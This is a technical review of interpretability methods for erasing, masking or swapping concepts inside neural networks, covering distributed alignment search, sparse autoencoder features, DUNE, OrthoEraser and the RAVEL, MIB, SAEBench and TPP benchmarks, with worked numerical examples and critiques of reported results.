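Linear guardedness doesn't rule out high accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still be informative about ranking when the class averages are equal. Suppose a score is 1 for 90% of sports articles, −9 for the other 10%, and 0 for all other articles. Both groups average zero, but a cut-off at 0.5 identifies 90% of sports articles with no false positives. Standard training wouldn't find this classifier, because it minimises a convex loss.

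Another limitation in multi-class tasks is that a class can remain recoverable after the distinction between it and the rest is erased. In the earlier example with four topics, LEACE and directional ablation can coincide, and both turn sports into an equal mixture of the four topics. The model's existing readout then no longer recognises sports, but a retrained four-way readout could give it a constant score of 0.5, which would be the highest score on sports articles but not on articles about the other three topics. Erasing the distinction between one class and the rest is therefore weaker than erasing all four labels, which would make the auxiliary classes unrecognisable too. The model's later nonlinear layers might recover the class in a similar way.

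### Swapping values in a learned subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023, tests whether a model stores a variable in a particular subspace. It replaces the variable's value with its value on another input, instead of deleting it. The method runs the model on a base input and a source input, then combines the two hidden states:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}})$$

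The rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Gradient descent adjusts them, with the model's weights fixed, to make the model give the answer it should give if only the chosen variable came from the source input. Damage to other variables counts as an error if it affects the model's answers on the training pairs, so DAS, unlike a plain difference of means, can learn to avoid interference.

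When two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, swapping the component along one direction can change that concept without affecting the other. Suppose sports lies along (0.6, 0.8) and the American signal along (0.8, −0.6). The base is an American sports article, (1.4, 0.2), and the source is a foreign article about something else, (−1.4, −0.2). Swapping the sports component gives (0.2, −1.4), which is exactly the activations of an American article about something else.

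If the American direction is (1, 0) instead, the base is (1.6, 0.8), the source is (−1.6, −0.8), and the right result is (0.4, −0.8). Swapping along the sports direction gives (−0.32, −1.76), which changes sports too much and makes the American score negative. No other single direction gives the right result for this pair either, because DAS reads and writes along the same direction. At best, DAS can find a direction that produces the correct answers without matching that result exactly.

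Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a swap can produce the right answers without changing the pathway the model normally uses. Suppose a number $x$ gives three neurons the activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the model outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron carries $x$ but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always zero. Normally, only the third neuron carries $x$ to the output.

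If $x$ is 1 for the base and 5 for the source, swapping along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally gives the activations (3, 2, 1). The output is now 5, as if the model had stored $x$ along that direction. The difference in the first neuron determined the size of the change, and the second neuron passed it on to the output. The third neuron still contains the base value.

The same problem can affect erasure. Ablating this direction in the source gives (2.5, −2.5, 5) and an output of zero, and the output is also zero for every other value of $x$. The third neuron still holds the number, but the dormant neuron cancels it in the output, so the erasure looks perfect. A later layer that reads only the third neuron could recover the number.

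Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in GPT-2, on a task where the model must predict who receives an object. They found an effective direction in an MLP layer where they didn't expect one, and its effectiveness depended on a component that the layer's output weights map to zero.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but acknowledged that the examples had advanced the field.

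The reply weakens the case that DAS generally finds illusory subspaces, but the three-neuron example still holds. Correct answers after a swap show that a direction can control the output, which may be enough for steering. Researchers need further evidence to conclude that the model normally uses the direction, such as a check that the swapped activations resemble those on real inputs. The swapped activations in the example don't, because the second neuron is always zero on real inputs.

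### Masking learned features

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a direction, and a weighted sum of a few of these directions approximates the hidden state:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is its activation on this input and $b$ is a constant vector. Masking a feature sets $f_i$ to zero, which removes $f_i(h)\,d_i$ from the sum.

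Unlike directional ablation, masking a feature leaves an input unchanged if the feature is inactive. Suppose a sports feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and is active only if the input's component along it exceeds 3.5. The sports article (3, 4) has a component of 5, so masking the feature reduces the article's vector to zero. The business article (4, −3) is at right angles to the direction, so its component is zero and it stays unchanged. The business article (5, 0) overlaps with the direction, but its component of 3 is below the threshold, so it also stays unchanged. Directional ablation reduced this article's score by more than a third.

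Overlap still causes damage when the encoder assigns an input the wrong activation. A stronger business article, (6, 0), has a sports component of 3.6, which wrongly activates the sports feature. An article about the business of sport, (8, 4), contains five units of each concept but has a sports component of 8. Masking the feature removes all 8 and lowers the business signal from 5 to 3.2. SAE features can also respond to several classes at different strengths, which is why range-based masking helped on some dictionaries.

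A common objection is that an SAE's reconstruction only approximates the hidden state. This approximation can lower a model's accuracy even before an intervention. Bağcı and colleagues replaced DINOv2's final representation with the reconstructions of several SAEs, without masking anything. ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.3% to between 81.3% and 82.9% for the five SAEs that best combined faithful reconstruction with interpretable features, and to 77.6% for the simplest SAE.

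The size of this loss varies by model. In a transformer trained with ImageNet labels, the same kinds of SAE lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, even though some reconstructions missed a fifth of the variance. One way to avoid the loss is to subtract only the masked feature from the original hidden state:

$$h' = h - f_i(h)\,d_i$$

When no feature is active, this intervention leaves the model unchanged. The part of the hidden state that the SAE can't reconstruct stays in place, including any information it contains about the target, so the intervention avoids unwanted damage but may not erase the target completely.

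Another objection is that training twice on the same data can produce different features. Bağcı and colleagues trained each type of SAE from three random starts, paired the most similar directions from different runs, and averaged their cosine similarities. The average was 0.87 for Archetypal SAE (a variant designed for stability), 0.81 for TopK, 0.51 for Matryoshka, and 0.13 for both JumpReLU and the simplest SAE. With about 6,000 features in 768 dimensions, random directions would also score roughly 0.13, so these last two SAEs may have been poorly trained.

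Variation between runs is a serious problem for the claim that a dictionary reveals the model's own concepts. It matters less for editing, because researchers can measure the side effects of edits made with one dictionary and keep using that dictionary. Those measurements may not hold for a dictionary from another run.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

DUNE, the method Bağcı and colleagues propose, avoids reconstruction error by splitting individual neurons into subunits that add up to the original. It relies on the assumption that different concepts reach a shared neuron through different neurons in the previous layer.

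For each neuron, DUNE collects the image regions that activate it most strongly. It multiplies each upstream activation by its weight to get each upstream neuron's contribution, then groups regions with similar patterns of contributions. Each group becomes a subunit. If an upstream neuron contributes mainly to one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight; otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.

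Suppose a neuron computes $2q_1 + 3q_2 + 4q_3$ from three upstream neurons. Dogs activate $q_1$ and $q_3$, while violins activate $q_2$ and $q_3$. DUNE would create a dog subunit, $2q_1 + 2q_3$, and a violin subunit, $3q_2 + 2q_3$. If each active upstream neuron has the value 1, a violin produces a total of 7, of which 2 comes from the dog subunit. Masking the dog subunit lowers the neuron's response to violins from 7 to 5 because the two concepts still overlap in the previous layer, at $q_3$. If they shared no upstream neuron, the masking would not change the response to violins.

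The subunits were easier to interpret than the original neurons. On DINOv2, the similarity score for their top images rose from 36.2 to 64.9, and the score for how well one concept predicts their activations rose from 10.5 to 34.1. Splitting each neuron's weights into random groups gave a similarity score of 35.7, so having more units doesn't explain the improvement. In small language models, some SAEs scored better than DUNE on several measures.

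Bağcı and colleagues emphasise that DUNE doesn't lower accuracy. This is guaranteed while every subunit stays active, because the subunits sum to the original neuron, but it doesn't show how much damage results from masking a subunit.

They tested this separately with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, on 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it. For each pair, they asked the model whether the object was present and identified the units that pushed its answer towards "yes". They then changed those units and compared the new caption with the original. They measured target removal, the share of captions that no longer mention the object, and non-target retention, the share of other objects that remain in the caption.

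Each row of their results uses a different intervention strength $s$, which sets a unit to $-s$ times its maximum activation. A strength of $s = 0$ is ordinary masking, a positive $s$ pushes the unit below zero, and a negative $s$ makes it strongly active. At $s = -5$, with every supporting unit selected, DUNE removed the target from 100% of captions but also removed every other object. High target removal can therefore mean only that the caption has collapsed.

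Comparing methods in the same row is also misleading. At $s = 0$, with all supporting units selected, DUNE removed the target from 69% of captions and kept 56% of other objects, while masking original neurons removed it from 19% and kept 78%. Comparing settings that remove the target about equally often is fairer. For each method, the table therefore shows the setting that kept the most other objects among those that removed the target from 45% to 55% of captions.

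| Units changed | Target removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 50.3% | 41.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 47.7% | 59.9% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.9% | 60.4% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 47.5% | 64.0% |
| DUNE | 54.1% | 67.0% |

At this level, DUNE kept 26 percentage points more of the other objects than interventions on neurons did. It kept only three points more than the best SAE, but also removed the target more often. Reconstruction error may explain part of the difference between DUNE and the SAE. With no feature changed, captions from the BatchTopK SAE kept 92.6% of other objects, compared with about 97% for DUNE and the original neurons. SAE edits that keep the part of the activation the SAE doesn't reconstruct might remove this difference.

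DUNE was also the only method in the table that reached this level by setting units to zero. The settings shown for the other methods push units below zero, which may itself have caused some damage. Zeroing SAE features removed the target in at most 12% of captions, perhaps because other features still carried enough information to name the object.

The two measures also treat synonyms differently. A language model judged whether the target or a close synonym was still in the caption, but retention required an exact word match, so a caption that replaced "sofa" with "couch" would count as having lost an object. This makes the interference look larger for every method.

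### Projecting an edit away from other features

In *OrthoEraser*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to find the features that an erasure would damage and then protect them. They work with text-to-image models and mainly erase nudity. The units they call neurons are features learned by an SAE.

They first selected the features that were more active on sensitive prompts than on harmless ones, and subtracted these features' contribution from the hidden state. They then passed the edited state through the SAE's encoder again. If the activation of another feature changed substantially, they counted it as coupled to the sensitive ones. The measure is the average size of the change:

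$$\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\,|z_j - z'_j|$$

where $z_j$ and $z'_j$ are the activations of feature $j$ before and after the subtraction. The features with the largest changes form the protected set. Finally, OrthoEraser removes from the edit everything that lies in the space spanned by the protected directions:

$$d^* = (I - QQ^\top)\,d_{\text{raw}}, \qquad \tilde h = h - \lambda d^*$$

Here $d_{\text{raw}}$ is the sum of the sensitive features' contributions, the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions that span the protected space, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit.

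In two dimensions, suppose the hidden state and the raw edit are both (3, 4), which lies along the target direction (0.6, 0.8). If the protected feature lies along (0.8, −0.6), it is at right angles to the edit, so the projection changes nothing and subtracting the edit removes the target completely. If the protected feature lies along (1, 0), the projected edit is (0, 4), and subtracting it leaves (3, 0). The protected score is still 3, but the target score has only fallen from 5 to 1.8.

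Raising $\lambda$ to 1.56 removes the rest of the target score and changes the hidden state to (3, −2.25). This makes the second neuron negative, which may affect features outside the protected set. In this example, protecting a second overlapping feature would leave no direction to edit. The number of protected features therefore determines the tradeoff between erasing the target and sparing everything else.

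An automatic detector found 646 exposed body parts in images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from a standard set of risky prompts. OrthoEraser reduced this to 5, compared with 17 for SNCE, a recent method that edits only a few neurons, and 121 for an older fine-tuning method. When Shi and colleagues applied OrthoEraser one layer earlier, the detector found 17, the same as for SNCE, so OrthoEraser's advantage over SNCE depends on the choice of layer.

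On ordinary captions, OrthoEraser scored 31.33 for how well images match their text, compared with 31.34 for the unedited model and 30.87 for SNCE. This is good evidence that OrthoEraser does little damage on average, but an average over many captions can hide the loss of a particular concept.

The reported difference in image quality is harder to trust. OrthoEraser scored 1.15 on FID, a measure of the distance between two collections of images, while the next-best methods scored 16.64. Shi and colleagues say they measured the distance from the original model's images, but researchers often measure it from real photographs. If the other methods' scores are distances from photographs, they aren't comparable to OrthoEraser's.

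The comparison with other methods also doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because those methods differ from OrthoEraser in many other ways. OrthoEraser protects features whose activations change when the sensitive features are removed. Such a feature may be harmless and overlap with the sensitive ones, in which case protecting it reduces interference. But it may instead carry part of the sensitive concept, and protecting it then preserves some of what the edit is supposed to erase.

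## Benchmarks that compare neurons with distributed features

Studies of distributed interventions mostly use their own tasks and metrics, so their results don't show whether a subspace from one study would work better than a neuron mask from another. A benchmark tests every method on the same task and model, with the same metric. The main benchmark comparisons still give conflicting results about how useful neurons are, partly because they use different kinds of neuron and different amounts of supervision.

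### Changing a city's country but not its language

A language model can complete sentences about Paris's country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an intervention can change one such attribute without changing the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes each.

A typical item starts with the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", which the model should complete with "Europe". The researchers also run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, and replace the part of the Paris hidden state that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part from the Tokyo run. If the model now answers "Asia", the swap has worked. They also make the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", and "Japanese" would count as interference.

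The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the new value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the original answer survives, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Huang and colleagues made the swaps in Llama2-7B, at the last token of the entity's name. Their neuron masks select coordinates of the hidden state, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace. Training adjusts the masks and the subspace until the swaps produce the right new answers. In a second version of each method, training also penalises changes to the other attributes.

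The table gives overall scores in percent for entities and for prompt wordings that the methods hadn't seen in training. The last two columns split the result for unseen cities.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts | Cities, cause | Cities, isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
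| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Neuron mask, trained for both scores | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| DAS, trained for both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The fairest way to compare neurons with directions is to train a neuron mask and DAS on the same objective. DAS scores higher in all four such comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

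The training goal also affects interference. When the target was a city's country, ordinary DAS changed the country on 84% of prompts but preserved the other attributes on only 30%. DAS trained both to change the country and to preserve the other attributes did so on 66% and 83% of prompts, respectively. Much of the interference from ordinary DAS was therefore avoidable, but training that never includes the auxiliary concepts does not penalize it.

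The overall score is easy to misread because an intervention that did nothing would score roughly 48%. Huang and colleagues kept mainly prompts that Llama2-7B answered correctly, with an average accuracy of about 95%, so leaving the model alone would give an isolation score of about 95% and a cause score near zero. The SAE's overall score of 48.6% is no better than that. On cities, its isolation score is high mostly because its swaps rarely changed anything.

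This was also a weak test of SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained each one on 100,000 sentences and used a linear classifier to choose its features, but they chose neurons by the effect of swapping them. The neurons could have performed better because of this difference in selection method.

Every supervised method had trouble separating some attributes, particularly country from language and latitude from longitude. This may be partly a problem with the score. If an intervention changes a model's output to place Paris in Japan, it isn't clearly a mistake for the model to also output Japanese as the language spoken there. RAVEL counts that answer as interference, even though it could follow from a successful change of country.

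The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from one model released in 2023. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, later reused the cities and Nobel laureates. A subspace and a mask trained together scored 87% there, while the best method in the original test averaged 67% on unseen entities of the same two types. The two tests used different models, so the gap doesn't measure progress in methods alone, but it shows that the original scores weren't a general upper limit.

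### Selecting every kind of unit in the same way

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), removed the difference in how units are selected. For each type of unit (hidden-state coordinates, principal components or SAE features), a trained mask chooses the units that produce the right answers when swapped. DAS again learns its own directions.

Each task tests a hypothesis about a step in the model's reasoning. One question states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with brown as option D. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the options in a second question are labelled W, X, Y and Z, and the second one is right. Copying only the position from the second question into the first should produce B, while copying only the letter should produce X. A method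 that can't separate the two variables will get at least one of these wrong.

In an addition task, the variable is whether the model carries a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If the second sum's carry value of 0 replaces the first sum's value of 1, the model should answer 32 instead of 42 for the first sum.

The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The science questions come from a school-level multiple-choice test, and the three city attributes come from RAVEL.

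| Units swapped | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Carry | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) | 75 (83) | 63 (70) |
| Coordinates | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) | 68 (80) | 58 (64) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) | 62 (74) | 53 (57) |
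| SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) | 64 (72) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) | 53 (62) | 47 (57) |

SAE features scored below plain coordinates in every column, by 3 to 14 points on average over layers. Both were selected with the same kind of mask, so the selection method can't explain the gap. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose.

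In Gemma-2-2B, the result depends more on the layer. At each method's best layer, SAE features were one point ahead of coordinates on a city's continent and language, but nine points behind on its country. The safer conclusion is therefore that SAE features offered no general advantage, rather than that they were always worse.

On the city tasks, half the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same, and Mueller and colleagues use only prompts that the model answers correctly. An intervention that changes nothing would therefore score about 50%. Compared with that baseline, SAE features achieved little on the country attribute in Llama, averaging 50% and reaching 57% at the best layer. Even DAS reached only 64%.

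DAS had the highest average in every column, but it had the advantage of learning its units from the task, while the other methods choose from a fixed list. It can also reproduce any neuron mask with the same number of dimensions, because swapping a set of coordinates is the same as swapping the subspace they span. With ideal training and enough dimensions, DAS therefore can't do worse than the best mask on its training data. Its lead shows that directions outside the coordinate axes are useful for control, but not that the model uses the learned subspace as a unit.

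DAS can still do worse than other methods in a single layer. On the science questions in Gemma, DAS changed the answer letter correctly in at most 94% of cases, compared with 99% for coordinates and 100% for swapping the whole vector. A layer that contains only the answer needs no disentangling, so the average over layers is more informative here because it includes layers that still contain both variables.

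No method found the carry variable well. Gemma's results were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may encode it nonlinearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that use nonlinear functions to find the variables improved the results substantially in a later competition based on MIB. But more flexible methods can more easily construct a variable that the model doesn't use, so their higher scores are weaker evidence about the model's own representation.

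RAVEL and MIB both test interventions that replace one plausible value with another. They don't test interventions that delete a concept, and their scores don't include damage to the model's performance on ordinary text.

### Deleting the features for one class

Karvonen and colleagues' targeted probe perturbation (TPP) is closer to masking a class. They use two datasets with five classes each. One contains short biographies labelled by profession, such as dentist or architect, and the other contains product reviews labelled by category, such as musical instruments or electronics.

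For each class, they train a linear probe to distinguish its texts from the others. They then find the SAE features that contribute most to the probe for one class, set them to zero and measure the accuracy of all five probes. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before the mask, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after masking the features for class $i$, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

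Suppose the mask for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the accuracy of the other four probes by an average of 5 percentage points. Dentists would then contribute 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 to the score. The published formula has the opposite sign, although Karvonen and colleagues treat higher scores as better.

This is essentially the score that Fereidouni and colleagues use for masks, but it uses probes instead of the model's answers. It obscures the size of each drop in the same way.

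Zeroing features is a stricter test than steering with them. Steering strongly with a few features may change a model's behaviour even if a concept is spread over many more, but zeroing removes the concept only if the selected features include all of it. Karvonen and colleagues tried masks of 5 to 500 features and focused on masks of 20, few enough for a person to inspect.

Of the seven types of SAE tested in Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail, did best on TPP. The simplest type, the ReLU SAE, did worst. In a separate set of published SAEs, larger dictionaries scored lower. This may be because a larger dictionary splits a concept over more features, so a fixed number of features covers less of it.

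TPP scores were highest for SAEs with more than 400 features active per token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. This counts against the idea that sparser features are cleaner. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that too much sparsity may force several concepts into one feature.

TPP measures the relevant kind of interference, but the ranking includes only types of SAE and a baseline of principal components, not plain neurons. It therefore doesn't show whether features cause less interference than neurons.

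This test also measures what information a probe can read from one layer, whether or not the model uses that information to answer. Later layers can't compensate for the masking, because the test doesn't run the model again after applying the mask. Karvonen and colleagues also add back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so any class information in that part stays available to the probe.

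In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model, which is hard to explain. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing the two because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. But a lower starting accuracy leaves less room for accuracy to fall, so it doesn't obviously explain a higher score. The random model's probes may have had narrower margins, which would make their answers easier to change. Whatever the cause, a high TPP score isn't evidence that the features represent anything the model learned.

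Small differences between SAE types also deserve caution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that current benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to distinguish improvements in SAE design. They propose artificial data in which the true features are known. Probes that used SAE features did poorly at detecting concepts even in this data, where every true feature is a direction by construction.

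### How few neurons control a verb

Neurons do much better in a test of how many units a model needs for one behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder items put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the right verb is "have".

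A circuit here is a set of units that is supposed to account for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb, which can be written $m$. They compared this gap in the full model $M$, in a model where only the circuit $C$ keeps its activations, and in a model where no unit does:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

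To measure faithfulness, the researchers replace the activation of each unit outside the circuit with its mean. To measure completeness, they replace the activations inside the circuit instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit replaced, 4.6 with only the circuit intact, and 1.2 with only the circuit replaced. Then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

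The result depended heavily on which values were treated as neurons. Earlier studies used the coordinates of an MLP's output, which the model adds to the hidden state. Arora and colleagues used the MLP's intermediate values instead, and needed circuits about a hundredth as large. They attribute this to the nonlinear function inside the MLP, which gives the intermediate values a privileged basis that the output coordinates lack.

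SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP neurons when units were ranked with integrated gradients, the usual method. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which estimates a neuron's effect in one backward pass. It treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers and multiplies the resulting gradient by the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAE features closed. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

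The SAEs in this comparison were ready-made, with eight times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions. Arora and colleagues let the circuits include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, so they didn't simply exclude whatever the SAE had missed. They found further support for their conclusions in two Gemma 2 models.

However, a small circuit isn't necessarily specific to one task. Faithfulness and completeness show that the 200 neurons are nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for agreement, as long as the attention layers still run, but not what else those neurons do. If they also help the model choose tenses or names, masking them could cause a lot of interference, and the circuit would still get a perfect score. The same is true of the SAE features in the comparison, so the test doesn't show which kind of unit would cause less interference.

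Arora and colleagues also studied questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as mapping the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer. This extends the result beyond grammar, but it is again evidence that steering controls the target, not that it leaves other concepts unaffected.

### Why the rankings differ

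MIB and the circuit study both found that SAE features had no clear advantage over neurons. MIB also found that supervised subspaces did better than hidden-state coordinates, but Arora and colleagues' main comparison didn't include supervised subspaces, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. It is unclear whether a learned subspace would also beat their 200 MLP neurons.

RAVEL and MIB mostly tested neurons as coordinates of the hidden state, which puts them at a disadvantage. The hidden state has no privileged basis, so a mask that captures most of a concept also captures parts of others. This fits the neuron mask's results on cities, where it often changed the target attribute but preserved the others on only about half of the prompts. MLP neurons might separate attributes better, and RAVEL's overall ranking shouldn't count as evidence against them.

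SAEBench contains two results that favour learned features more clearly. When Karvonen and colleagues limited a classifier to a few units, every SAE significantly outperformed a baseline that used hidden-state coordinates and had an accuracy of 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B. A language model was also much better at predicting when SAE features would be active than when MLP neurons would be. These findings are compatible with MIB's, because a single SAE feature can be a better detector than a single coordinate even though a trained mask over many coordinates controls the model at least as well. Someone who wants to read a model's concepts one unit at a time could therefore reasonably prefer different units from someone who wants to edit them.

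RAVEL's attributes also differ in kind from the classes of a topic task. A city has a country and a language at the same time, so an ideal intervention can replace one and keep the other. Topic classes exclude each other, so removing one forces the model to give its texts another label. Attributes also have many more values than a single class does. RAVEL includes 158 countries, and for most attributes DAS did better with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions than with fewer, whereas a single class may need only one direction. How well a method isolates a city's attributes is therefore only weak evidence of whether it would spare the other 13 classes on DBPedia-14.

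None of these comparisons includes range-based masking, so the evidence on ranges for both neurons and SAE features still comes from Haider, Fereidouni and their colleagues, who didn't test ranges on MLP neurons. TPP would be the easiest benchmark to extend because it already has a target class, auxiliary classes and a fixed number of masked units. Running it on MLP neurons and SAE features, each with and without ranges, would show how much interference the choice of unit prevents and how much the range prevents. The experiment would also have to measure the effect on the model's own answers, since masking that lowers a probe's accuracy may not affect them in the same way.
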